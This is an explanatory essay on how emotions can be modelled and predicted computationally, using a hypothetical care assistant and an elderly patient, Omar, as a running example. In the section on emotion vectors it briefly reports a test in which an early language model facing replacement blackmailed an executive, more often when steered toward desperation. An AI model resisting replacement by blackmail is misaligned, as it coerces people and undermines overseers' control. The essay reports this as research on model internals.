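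In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs each episode of emotion afresh from bodily sensations, the situation, and concepts learned from the person's culture. She rejects the idea that each emotion has a fixed pattern. In support, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a large review of brain-imaging studies that found no brain regions consistently and specifically active for particular emotions.

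Barrett's theory can accommodate every detail in the table, especially the differences between people. It is much less useful for writing a program, because it does not specify which feeling follows from which details. To predict Omar's shame, the assistant would need a good deal of information about his past, culture and body. There may also be no fact about whether he is ashamed or angry apart from how he makes sense of what he feels.

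### Deriving Omar's anger

Appraisal theories are the easiest to turn into explicit rules. The best-known rules come from Ortony, Clore and Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). They wanted artificial intelligence programs to be able to reason about emotion. Their model divides 22 types of emotion into three main groups, according to whether the person is reacting to an event, somebody's action or an object. A person judges an event by whether it furthers their goals, an action by whether it meets their standards, and an object by whether it appeals to them.

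Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, translated all of these types except love and hate into logic. Anger, for example, combines reproach with distress. Suppose the assistant rings Lena every Sunday with Omar's shopping list, and this Sunday it also tells her about the tablets. Omar is angry if all of the following are true:

1. He believes that the assistant made the call.
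2. By standards that he accepts as his own, it should not have let Lena find out by making the call.
3. Before the call, he thought that Lena would probably still not know about the tablets after it.
4. He believes that she knows now.
5. He wants her not to know.

Conditions 1 to 4 together amount to reproach. Conditions 4 and 5 amount to distress, which in the logic is simply

Distress(φ) = Omar believes φ, and Omar wants not-φ

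where φ stands for "Lena knows about the tablets".

The rules give sensible results when a condition is missing. If Omar learned beforehand that the assistant would tell Lena, condition 3 fails, and he is distressed without being angry. If he does not mind Lena knowing but thinks that machines should keep secrets, condition 5 fails, and he feels only reproach. If Lena found out because of a fault in the dispenser, there was no action to reproach anyone for. Adam and colleagues count only intentional acts as actions, so a sneeze is an event.

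The logic also handles mixed feelings. A man who receives a letter about an inheritance may be sad that a relative has died and happy about the money, and Adam and colleagues treat these as separate consequences of the letter. Similarly, Omar could be distressed that Lena knows about the tablets and happy that she is coming to visit.

The 22 types do not include humiliation, and the account of shame is rather narrow. Ortony and colleagues give the example of a rich, elegant woman who feels ashamed when somebody catches her stealing clothes. In the logical version, she is ashamed because she has done something that violates her standards and that she would not have expected of herself, whether or not anyone catches her. What Lena thinks of him may hurt Omar most. The logic can express his belief that she now thinks less of him and his wish that she did not, but without an added rule, it classifies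 the result only as distress, not humiliation.

Adam and colleagues also left out how strong an emotion is. In their logic, what a person finds desirable never changes, so Omar would remain distressed for as long as he believed that Lena knew, even though he will probably get over it by the end of the week. The assistant can therefore use the rules to predict which feelings to expect, but not how strong they will be or how long they will last, both of which Jeremy's formula requires.

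### Does morality need more than valence?

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand, either by accident while trying to help him or out of contempt. The pain may be as bad either way, but the contempt makes him feel a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us.

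Suppose the assistant predicts a score of −2 for Omar for three days. He might be sad because Lena is moving abroad, or he might resent the assistant for breaking a promise. The score is the same in both cases, but only resentment suggests that somebody has wronged him and may owe him an apology. Humiliation suggests more specifically that someone has lowered him in other people's eyes.

A hedonist could reply that these differences matter only because they affect how unpleasant things will be later. Resentment may last longer than sadness, or lead Omar to stop confiding in the assistant, and the hedonist need only count those effects. This reply is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks Omar has grounds for complaint even if he soon feels better.

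A better objection is that predicting the feeling may add nothing to what the assistant already knows. To derive Omar's anger from the five conditions, the assistant must already know that the call violates his standards. If it knows that it promised to keep quiet, it can count the broken promise against calling without predicting any resentment. Resentment can also be unjustified; Omar's neighbour, for example, may resent the foreign nurse merely for coming to the door.

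But the assistant will rarely know all of Omar's standards, and his feelings can help it fill the gaps. Suppose he was furious when it mentioned his tablets in front of a visitor. It could infer that he regards them as private, which it could not have learned from knowing only that he felt bad. So the assistant needs to represent more than valence partly because specific emotions are evidence of what people object to. It should not rely on this evidence too much, because someone used to being ignored may feel only sad when others wrong him.

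Ortony and colleagues use "resentment" for displeasure at another person's good fortune, such as what an employee feels when a colleague he thinks incompetent gets a large pay rise. Strawson uses the word for something closer to what they call anger. A program that confused the two might mistake a justified complaint for envy.

### Guessing the emotion from appraisals

Scherer and Meuleman's study also tested how well appraisals identify an emotion. After choosing their labels, the 5,969 participants answered questions about 25 appraisals of the event. A program compared their answers with 13 profiles, one for each emotion, which the researchers had written in advance from Scherer's theory. It then named the emotion with the closest profile.

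The program's first guess matched a label the person had chosen in 51% of cases, while a random guess would match one of two labels about 15% of the time. The researchers count only 7% of cases as complete matches. In the other 44%, the person had chosen two labels and the program found one of them.

Only 10% of participants said that the program was completely wrong, but they seem to have rated it generously. For 2,641 people, neither its first guess nor its second matched their labels, yet only 542 of them called it wrong.

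The program did worst on shame and guilt. The researchers grouped the 13 labels into four families, and the program chose the right family 58.6% of the time overall. Of the 472 people whose main label was shame or guilt, it placed only 23 (4.9%) in the right family. It put 309 of them in the family that contains fear and sadness. It also put more of the angry participants there (740) than in the anger family (474). So the program often missed the feelings from which an assistant could infer that Omar thought he had done something wrong, or that somebody had wronged him. A program that learned its profiles from data might do better than one that took them from a theory.

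The test was easier than the assistant's task in one respect, because the participants supplied the appraisals themselves. They described events that had already happened, and they had just chosen the labels, which may have influenced their answers. The assistant would have to predict how Omar will appraise a call it has not made yet, and any mistakes in that prediction would add to the program's errors.

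### Emotion concepts inside language models

A language model learns to predict text without being given a list of appraisals. Because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, representing what people feel helps the model predict what they will write. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions, then change the numbers and see whether the model's answers change.

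In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how ten openly available models infer emotion, using 6,800 short descriptions of events whose writers had also reported their emotions and appraisals. Simple classifiers could identify the emotion from a model's activations, about as well from the middle layers as from later ones. When the researchers copied middle-layer activations from one description into the model's processing of another, the model often answered with the first description's emotion.

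They then looked for appraisals. For each one, such as how far somebody else was responsible for the event, they found a direction in the activations and removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals. Calling the remaining direction z, they changed the activations x to

x + β z / ‖z‖

where β sets the size and direction of the push. In the smallest model, pushing towards "somebody else was responsible" made it answer "anger" more often, and pushing the other way made it answer "guilt" more often. This is the difference between the assistant telling Lena and Omar letting the secret slip. The researchers examined only descriptions that the model had labelled correctly, so their results tell us little about its mistakes. They also say that the appraisals may merely accompany the emotions inside the model without causing them.

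Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model wrote stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector. The vectors varied most along a direction that correlated with people's ratings of valence (0.81), and second most along one that correlated with ratings of arousal (0.66). But these directions accounted for only 26% and 15% of the variation, so the model represents much more about emotions than Russell's two scales can express.

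The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was still cheerful. Evidently, an active vector does not always mean that the model attributes the emotion to the speaker. In dialogues, the model used different vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's.

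The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They found none that tracked anyone's emotional state throughout a conversation. The model may recover earlier feelings by looking back at the text when they are relevant. If so, an assistant built on such a model might need a record of Monday's quarrel to predict that Omar will still be angry on Friday.

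Language models seem to do worst at representing how much one person's emotion can differ from another's. *Too Categorical to be Human* put the same questions to people and to eight models. Each question named an everyday situation and one of 15 emotions, and asked for a rating from 1 to 11 on one of 17 appraisals. A simple classifier trained to identify the named emotion from the ratings had an f-score of only 0.26 with people's ratings, but between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Compared with people's ratings, the models' were more alike for different cases of the same emotion and further apart for different emotions. This pattern was strongest in GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the most advanced models in the test.

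This tidiness could be a problem for Omar. If he says he feels guilty, a model may respond as if he means the usual kind of guilt, about something he has done, when he feels guilty about being a burden to Lena. Asking a second model may not help much, because the models' answers matched each other more closely than those of groups of people did.

The models' answers were also hard to make less uniform. Leaving the emotion's name out of the question helped a little, and telling a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality made almost no difference. Giving a model a personality, such as a neurotic one, made its answers more varied, but the personalities that increased variety most also made its answers less like people's.

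### Why a representation is not a feeling

The emotion vectors in Claude affect what it does. In one test, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to zero when the researchers pushed them the other way. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions", but stress that these do not imply that the model feels anything.

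A model uses the same emotion vectors for anyone in the text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. The "afraid" vector can be active because the model is writing a ghost story, so its activity alone doesn't mean the model is afraid.

The way models learn also explains the vectors without assuming that models feel anything. Representing how fear differs from anger helps a program predict human writing, whether or not the program can be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that even a much simpler program would arrange emotion words by valence and arousal. The blackmail experiment is consistent with this explanation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that a concept can affect what a model writes because the model uses it to predict text, so manipulating the concept should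 change the output even if the model feels nothing.

Goldenberg and Gross go further and doubt that these states function as emotions. When a person becomes afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they get ready to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think that Claude's vectors only influence what it writes, as any other feature of the text would. They would accept that a model had emotions if its whole way of processing changed comparably, even without bodily arousal or conscious feeling. They may be too confident that Claude's processing does not change in this way, because the experiments they discuss mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, not whether its attention narrowed. Sofroniew and colleagues also question whether a lasting state is the right thing to look for in a model that can consult the earlier text at every step.

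None of this proves that language models feel nothing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests that better evidence of feeling would be an internal structure that followed the system's own history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain. The assistant can represent Omar's humiliation without such a structure, as long as its representation matches what Omar feels, and the best way to check that is to ask him.

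## How can a feeling be computed from a person's beliefs and wishes?

The logical rules for anger and distress leave out how strong a feeling is, and they assume the assistant knows what Omar wants and believes. Some researchers study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to reason from them. They have written programs that calculate how strong a feeling will be and infer some of a person's wishes from what he does. The best-tested programs deal with people playing simple games for money.

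### Sixty dollars on a wheel

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, showed 100 people a series of stick figures who each spun a wheel with three prizes. Prizes with a bigger share of the wheel looked more likely to come up, but the program chose the results at random, regardless of the shares. After each spin, participants rated on nine-point scales how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt.

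The researchers tried seven features of a spin as predictors of these ratings, and three were enough for most of the emotions: the amount won, the prediction error and the absolute size of that error. The prediction error is the amount won minus what the wheel would pay on average in fair spins. In *affCog analysis*, which contains the researchers' code and results, the equation for happiness is roughly

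happiness = 4.5 + 0.039 × win + 0.035 × PE − 0.0175 × |PE|

where PE is the prediction error in dollars. Suppose a figure wins $60. If the wheel pays $40 on average, the prediction error is +20 and the predicted happiness is 7.2. If the wheel pays $80 on average, the error is −20 and the predicted happiness is only 5.8. Because of the last term, each dollar below the average lowers happiness by 0.0525 for a given prize, while each dollar above it adds only 0.0175.

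The full equation also has a term for near misses. It made no detectable difference in this experiment, but it did when the researchers pooled about 3,000 ratings from three experiments.

The same equations also work backwards. In another experiment, 122 people saw how a figure felt but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgements with Bayes' rule:

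P(prize | feelings) ∝ P(feelings | prize) × P(prize)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A prize is a good explanation of the figure's feelings if it takes up a large share of the wheel and usually makes people feel that way. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgements.

The lottery model leaves out most of what matters about Omar. Its figures make no decisions and don't interact with anyone, so two figures who win the same prize on the same wheel always get the same prediction. About 59% of the variation in the ratings lay along one dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant, perhaps because people have little reason to feel guilty or betrayed over a wheel spin. An assistant with this model could treat a call to Lena as better or worse news than Omar expected, but it could not represent his wish that she not know.

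### Split or Steal

Houlihan and colleagues therefore chose a game in which players make decisions, affect each other and have an audience. In the last round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two players, say Arthur and Bella, compete for a pot of money. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the audience, and both may promise to split.

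A player who wanted only money would always steal, because stealing never pays less than splitting. Yet players on the show split about half the time, so they must usually want something besides money.

The researchers' program has three modules. Module 1 uses Arthur's choice to infer what he wants and believes. Module 2 compares the result of the game with those wishes and beliefs. Module 3 turns the comparisons into predicted emotions.

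### Inferring Arthur's wishes from his choice

Module 1 uses inverse planning, which means inferring what someone wants and believes by asking which wishes and beliefs would have led them to act as they did. To do this, the program first needs a theory of how wishes lead to choices. It assumes that the utility of a result to Arthur, or how good it is by his own standards, is

U = w₁ × v(money − reference) − w₂ × v(advantage) − w₃ × v(disadvantage)

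Here "money" is what Arthur wins, and "reference" is what he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot. "Advantage" is how much more than Bella he gets, and "disadvantage" is how much less. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much he cares about money, about not taking more than his share and about not getting less. The function v is a kind of logarithm, so the second $50,000 adds less than the first.

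Arthur doesn't know what Bella will do. If he thinks the probability that she will split is p, the expected utility of his choice a is

E[U(a)] = p × U(a, Bella splits) + (1 − p) × U(a, Bella steals)

He is also on television, and he may want viewers to think him fair whether he is or not. The program simulates viewers who infer Arthur's three weights from his choice. If ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and ŵ₃ are the weights they would infer, the program adds

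−r₁ × v(ŵ₁ × pot) + r₂ × v(ŵ₂ × pot) + r₃ × v(ŵ₃ × pot)

The weights r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how much Arthur cares about each part of his reputation. He loses utility if his choice makes him look greedy and gains some if it makes him look like someone who minds unfairness. Both effects grow with the size of the pot.

People don't always choose what is best by their own standards. The program allows for this with a softmax rule:

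P(a) ∝ exp(λ × E[U(a)])

The number λ determines how reliably a player picks the better option. If splitting is better for Arthur by one unit of utility, he splits 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 95% of the time when λ is 3.

Finally, the program runs this theory of choice backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(w, r, p | a) ∝ P(a | w, r, p) × P(w, r, p)

The last factor is how common each combination of wishes and beliefs is among players. Suppose, to simplify, that half of all players are fair-minded and split 80% of the time, while the other half are greedy and split 20% of the time. If Arthur splits, the probability that he is fair-minded rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The program makes this calculation for all six weights and Arthur's belief about Bella at once.

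The program infers from Arthur's decision to split that he probably cares less about money than a player who steals, that he dislikes taking more than his share, and that he expected Bella to split too. Human observers drew very similar conclusions. If he stole, they thought he cared more about looking like a strong competitor.

### What Arthur feels when Bella chooses

Module 2 computes four kinds of appraisal. Achieved utility is how good the result is by Arthur's own standards, and prediction error is how far it differs from what he expected. The two counterfactual kinds compare the result with what would have happened if Arthur had chosen differently, or if Bella had.

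In a simplified example that counts only money, in plain dollars, the pot is $100,000. Arthur splits and believes there is a 0.7 chance that Bella will split too, so he expects 0.7 × $50,000, or $35,000.

| | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur wins | $50,000 | $0 |
| Prediction error | +$15,000 | −$35,000 |
| He would have won by stealing | $100,000 | $0 |
| He would have won if Bella had chosen differently | $0 | $50,000 |

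If Bella splits, Arthur should feel joy, because he has won money, and more than he expected. He should also feel relief and gratitude, because she could have left him with nothing. If she steals, he should be disappointed, since she could have given him $50,000 and he thought she probably would. But he has no financial reason to regret his own choice, because he would have won nothing by stealing either.

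The full model also accounts for how likely Arthur thought Bella's other choice was. If she steals, the model multiplies the $50,000 he missed by 0.7, the chance he gave her of splitting, which gives $35,000. If he had given her only a 0.1 chance of splitting, the result would be $5,000, and his prediction error would be −$5,000.

Money alone can't explain guilt. Suppose Arthur steals and Bella splits. He wins $100,000, which is more than the $70,000 he expected and the $50,000 he would have won by splitting. A model based only on money would therefore predict joy but not guilt. Adding the fairness terms allows the model to predict guilt, because Arthur won $100,000 more than Bella and they would have won equal amounts if he had split.

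Predicting envy also requires the fairness terms. Whenever Bella steals, Arthur goes home with nothing. If he split, she gets $100,000 more than he does, but if he also stole, neither gets anything. Observers predicted that he would feel more envy and contempt if he had split, and more guilt and regret if he had stolen. If he cared only about money, we would expect him to feel worse after stealing, because he had hoped for $70,000, compared with only $35,000 if he had split.

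Of the 20 emotions in the model, embarrassment is probably the closest to Omar's humiliation. The researchers connect embarrassment with what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Arthur may be embarrassed that he trusted Bella in front of an audience, although distrusting her would not have won him any money.

Module 3 translates 19 appraisals into 20 emotions, from devastation to joy. The program calculates each emotion's strength, between 0 and 1, as

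strength = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 0.4 × (sum of weight × appraisal) + b

Each emotion has its own weights and its own constant b. The program learned the weights from observers' predictions, with a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero, whereas Scherer and Meuleman wrote their profiles from a theory. For instance, it learned to predict that a player feels more gratitude when the other player could have taken advantage of him but didn't, especially if he hates ending up with less.

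### How well the program matched observers

To train the program, the researchers asked 554 people to watch a clip from the show that ended before the players revealed their choices. For each of eight games, they then saw a photograph of one player, both players' choices and the size of the pot, and predicted how strongly that player would feel each emotion. The pots ranged from $2 to $207,365.

For the test, another 1,512 people did the same for 20 players with short descriptions, such as a software engineer at Google or a doctor volunteering in South Africa. The program started from other observers' ratings of what each player valued and expected, rather than working these out itself.

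The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 only if the program's numbers match the observers' exactly. They also tested two versions of the program with parts missing.

| Version | All emotion predictions | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without social values | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The version without inverse planning treated players as if they had chosen at random, so it could not infer their wishes from their choices. It did noticeably worse on envy, relief, gratitude, pride and joy, and it could not capture surprise at all. Observers thought players were most surprised when they split and the other player stole, which makes sense only if people who split usually expect the other player to split too.

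The version without social values did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It even did badly on joy, because observers expected someone who split and took half the pot to be about as happy as someone who stole and took it all. This version also had no counterfactuals, so we can't attribute its whole disadvantage to the missing social values.

The scores for all predictions are less impressive than they look, because the game has only four possible results and a table of average ratings for each might also have fitted well. Predicting how players in the same situation will differ is harder. For example, observers thought the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than a city councilman did, and predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if he split and his opponent stole. The full model made the same prediction. Its score of 0.439 is only moderate, but observers often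 disagreed about how a given player would differ from the others.

The researchers expected the descriptions to evoke stereotypes, and the model presumably reproduced them. There may be no good reason to think engineers are more envious than councilmen. An assistant that started from common assumptions about 81-year-old men could misjudge Omar in the same way.

More importantly, Houlihan and colleagues compared the program's output with observers' predictions, not with players' feelings. They wanted to model the theory ordinary people use to predict emotions, whether or not it is true. The games were hypothetical, so there were no players' feelings to measure. The lottery model has the same limitation because its players were stick figures. So 0.854 measures how well the program predicts what onlookers would say about Arthur. If onlookers misjudge how players feel, a program that reasons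 exactly as they do will make the same mistakes.

### Choosing actions by their predicted feelings

The model can also help choose what to do. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, showed 300 people the results of Split or Steal games and asked them what should have been different to make a certain player feel more of a particular emotion. Participants could change that player's choice, the other player's choice, or neither.

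The program simulated each option with the existing model, predicted how strongly the player would feel the emotion, and applied the softmax rule to the predictions. Its probabilities correlated at 0.86 with how often people chose each option, compared with 0.46 for a version based only on money. In a second experiment, people designed whole games to produce an emotion. The program matched most of their decisions about the players' choices, but it favored no pot size in cases where nearly everyone chose a large one.

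Participants had to think of ways to devastate a player as well as ways to delight one, and the program used the same method to find both. The method finds actions that would produce a given feeling, but someone has to decide which feelings to aim for.

It may be safer for Omar's assistant not to start from a target emotion at all. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, describe how a program could fix a desired emotion and work back to an action that would cause it. But an assistant that aimed only to keep Omar calm might overlook what this did to Lena. It should list the actions open to it and predict all the important feelings that each would cause. For an action a, the expected strength of one of Omar's feelings is

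E[feeling | a] = sum over w and o of P(w | what he has done) × P(o | a, w) × E[feeling | w, o]

where w stands for the wishes and beliefs he may have, and o for what may happen.

Suppose Omar fell last month and asked the assistant not to tell Lena. Suppose half of all patients strongly want to manage alone, and 60% of these would make such a request, compared with 10% of the others. The probability that Omar strongly wants to manage alone is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. Suppose a call to Lena about the tablets would cause humiliation of 0.8 in someone with this wish and 0.2 in someone without it, while a private talk would cause 0.3 and 0.1. The assistant should then expect humiliation of about 0.71 if it calls Lena and 0.27 if it talks to Omar first. Without the request, it would have expected 0.5 and 0.2.

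It would then do the same for his other feelings and for Lena's. It could also learn from how he reacts. In their review, Ong and colleagues give the rule for inferring beliefs b and desires d from an emotion e and an outcome o:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

In one experiment, people read about someone who puts white powder in a colleague's coffee and then reacts to what happens to the colleague. If the colleague dies and the person who added the powder looks surprised, she may have thought it was sugar. Omar was furious when he heard the assistant mention his tablets to a visitor. With the same rule, the assistant could use that reaction to better predict how he would take a call to Lena.

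### Why Omar is harder than Arthur

The numbers for Omar are invented, and a real assistant would need a source for them. It would also need to know which wishes to consider. Houlihan and colleagues could describe their game with two choices, a pot and a set of rules, and they chose money, fairness and reputation as the wishes that mattered. They acknowledge that the relevant features of most real social situations are harder to pick out. Omar may want privacy, independence, Lena's respect and a long life, and he may also fear becoming a burden. If nobody includes that fear in the model, the program will never infer it, however much he reveals.

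The model also leaves out hope and fear, because they are about an uncertain future and it covers only feelings about a result that the player already knows. But fear is likely to be Lena's main feeling when she learns that her father has stopped taking his heart tablets.

Omar's anger will depend on why he thinks the assistant called. The assistant would be in Bella's position in the game, and none of the appraisals describes what Arthur thinks of her motives. The model includes what he would have received if she had chosen differently, but not whether she stole from greed or from fear that he would steal first. To predict resentment, the assistant would need to simulate Omar inferring its reasons. This seems possible, since the program already simulates viewers inferring Arthur's reasons, but it makes the calculation larger.

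The prediction also stops once Arthur has a feeling. Omar may be so humiliated that he unplugs the dispenser, which would put his heart at greater risk and frighten Lena more. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) describes a network for assistive robots in which beliefs and goals produce emotions, personality strengthens or weakens them, and emotions can create new goals or bias later beliefs. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad think the usual assumption that people act rationally leaves out too much of how individuals decide. They adapted the network to 15 participants and report that it predicted their states of mind and behaviour precisely, but 15 people are too few to show that it would work for most patients.

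A number between 0 and 1 also leaves out whom Omar is angry with and for how long. Ong, Soh and colleagues therefore suggest writing models of emotion as probabilistic programs, which include random steps and can be used to infer the likely causes of what we observe. Such a program could return a more detailed result that includes whom the anger is directed at. They had not built this part, though they thought it feasible.

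Even if somebody solved all these problems for Omar's tablets, the model might be useless the next day, when Omar refused to let a nurse in. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, argue that every existing probabilistic model describes particular people doing a particular task. They compare such models to circuit diagrams, which each describe one circuit rather than the theory of electromagnetism. A standard Bayesian network, for example, has a fixed number of variables, so it can't represent another person who walks into the room.

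They propose treating a theory of mind as a programming language instead. Their language, memo, has commands for what people know, want, think and choose. A programmer can combine these to describe any number of people reasoning about each other, such as Omar worrying about what Lena will think the assistant thinks of him. But by design, memo contains no other knowledge, so a person or another program still has to supply the facts about tablets and daughters and write the model of each new situation.

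### Letting a language model fill in the structure

Language models are an obvious source of such facts. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to suggest what a person might believe or want, and to estimate how likely the person's actions would be given each possibility. A separate program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. On a task modeled on earlier inverse planning research, this method came close to the best possible answers. It did better than language models alone, even with step-by-step reasoning, and it worked with small models that usually do badly on such tasks.

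*AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the modelling. For each question, it proposes a model of the person with variables such as goals and beliefs, adjusts the model repeatedly, and infers the variables from the person's behaviour. For Omar, such a system might start with his wish for privacy and add his worry about being a burden if that wish alone did not explain his behaviour. This could spare the programmer from having to foresee every wish. However, if the language model's estimate of how often proud old men hide things from their daughters is wrong, the program will reach a wrong conclusion even if it combines its estimates perfectly.

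Both systems infer beliefs and goals, but an assistant would need something else to predict feelings from them. Language models may help here too. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites several studies in which language models predicted appraisals nearly as well as human annotators. *CAREBench* (2026) tests the steps separately, by asking models to explain how a person would appraise a situation, rate the appraisals and predict the emotions. This could help a developer tell whether a system that failed to predict Omar's shame had misunderstood what the call meant to him or had chosen the wrong emotion.

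Expectations seem especially important. *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (2026) found that language models' accuracy depended most on working out what the person had expected. On their own, cues that something had violated an expectation tended to mislead the models. This fits Arthur's case, since nobody can calculate his prediction error without knowing that he expected $35,000. The models also predicted too often that a person's emotion would stay the same, which would be a serious fault in an assistant that has to predict how a phone call will change Omar's feelings.

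Language models may also give some appraisals too much weight. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tested them on stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a type of game that includes Split or Steal. The models connected unfairness with anger, as appraisal theory predicts, but their predictions of anger seemed to depend more on unfairness than on whether the person had got what he wanted. The correct answers came from the theory and earlier findings, not from people who had played the game.

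Other systems are meant to predict what happens after the first feeling. *Large Emotional World Model* (2025) makes emotion one of the variables that determine what happens next, so in principle such a system could predict that Omar's humiliation will lead him to unplug the dispenser.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting whether the assistant's latest reply will change how a user sees an event or plans to cope with it. The language model receives a description of the user's current view and plan. A separate program limits how large the predicted change may be, from none at all to a new way of seeing the event. This limit is sensible because one kind sentence is unlikely to change how someone feels about growing old.

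*EmoLLM* (2026) trains a system to make such predictions. The system writes out a graph that links the facts of a situation to the user's needs, appraisals and emotions, and to a strategy for replying. It then predicts how its reply would change these needs, appraisals and emotions, and the training rewards it when the predicted change is plausible. An assistant trained this way would at least have to predict Omar's reaction before replying. But a prediction that a kind word would cheer him up might be plausible enough to be rewarded even if Omar would actually have switched the assistant off.

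## How accurately do AI systems predict what people will feel?

To measure how often a system is wrong about people's feelings, researchers have to compare its predictions with the right answers, but they don't all agree on where to get those answers.

### Whose answer counts as correct?

Suppose the assistant predicts that a call to Lena will embarrass Omar but not anger him. Researchers could check this prediction against an expert's answer key, what most onlookers think Omar would feel, or what Omar himself says after the call.

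These standards often disagree. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) used appraisal theory to write an answer key for stories in which something safe or dangerous happens. According to the key, a person is devastated by a danger they did not expect and resigned to one they did. The researchers also asked ordinary people about the same stories. The key matched the most popular answer only 41% of the time, compared with 69% for individual people.

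Onlookers often disagree with the person who has the feeling. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared observers' ratings of recorded monologues with the speakers' own ratings, given just after speaking. For valence (how pleasant a feeling is), agreement was between 0.30 and 0.35, depending on how the ratings were combined, where 1 would be a perfect match. For arousal (how worked up the speakers felt), agreement was slightly below zero.

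To treat Omar well, an assistant needs to predict what he would honestly say he feels, because he is the one the call may hurt. If he is humiliated, a prediction of mild annoyance is wrong, even if a panel of psychologists would have agreed with it. Other people's judgments of his feelings are useful only as evidence of what he actually feels.

Self-reports can be wrong too. Omar may say he is fine because he wants to end the conversation, or he may have forgotten by Friday how bad Tuesday was. El-Tawil and her colleagues also used recordings of actors who rated their own feelings after watching themselves on video. These ratings agreed with observers' much better, at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, perhaps because watching the video led the actors to judge themselves as an observer would. So it matters when and how the assistant asks. But if Omar's answer is unreliable, asking him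 again more carefully would usually be better than asking somebody else.

### How well people do

A machine that often misjudged Omar might still do better than Lena, so it is worth knowing how good people are at this.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert argue that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and three colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after being refused tenure, a permanent job. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 3.4 on average, but people who had recently been refused it reported about 4.7. The professors also overestimated how happy tenure would make them, though by less. The researchers attribute the error to people forgetting how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

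If Lena makes the same mistake about her father, she may expect him to brood until Saturday even though he will be over it by Thursday. That difference was enough to reverse the result of Jeremy's formula.

Later researchers have questioned how large this bias is. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine and colleagues pointed out that many studies asked people to predict how they would feel if something happened, and later asked how they were feeling in general. Someone who imagines losing an election is thinking about the election, but someone who has lost one and is asked how happy he is may also be thinking about other parts of his life. When Levine and colleagues made it clear that both questions were about the event, people no longer overestimated much. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling separately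 analyzed earlier studies and found that people who predicted stronger feelings than others tended to have stronger feelings, with a correlation of about 0.3. So forecasts may be too high on average and still help identify who will suffer most.

Those studies are about predicting one's own feelings. The psychologist William Ickes studied how well people infer each other's thoughts and feelings. In his usual method, a camera records two people talking. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other person watches the same moments and guesses what they wrote. Raters give each guess 0, 1 or 2 points for how close it is. Strangers typically get about 20% of the possible points, and friends and married couples about 30% or a little more. Lena has known her father for a long time, which should therefore help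 her, but perhaps less than she thinks.

Trying harder to imagine the other person's point of view does not seem to help. In 25 experiments reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that people who tried it were no more accurate overall. People became more accurate when they could ask the other person questions.

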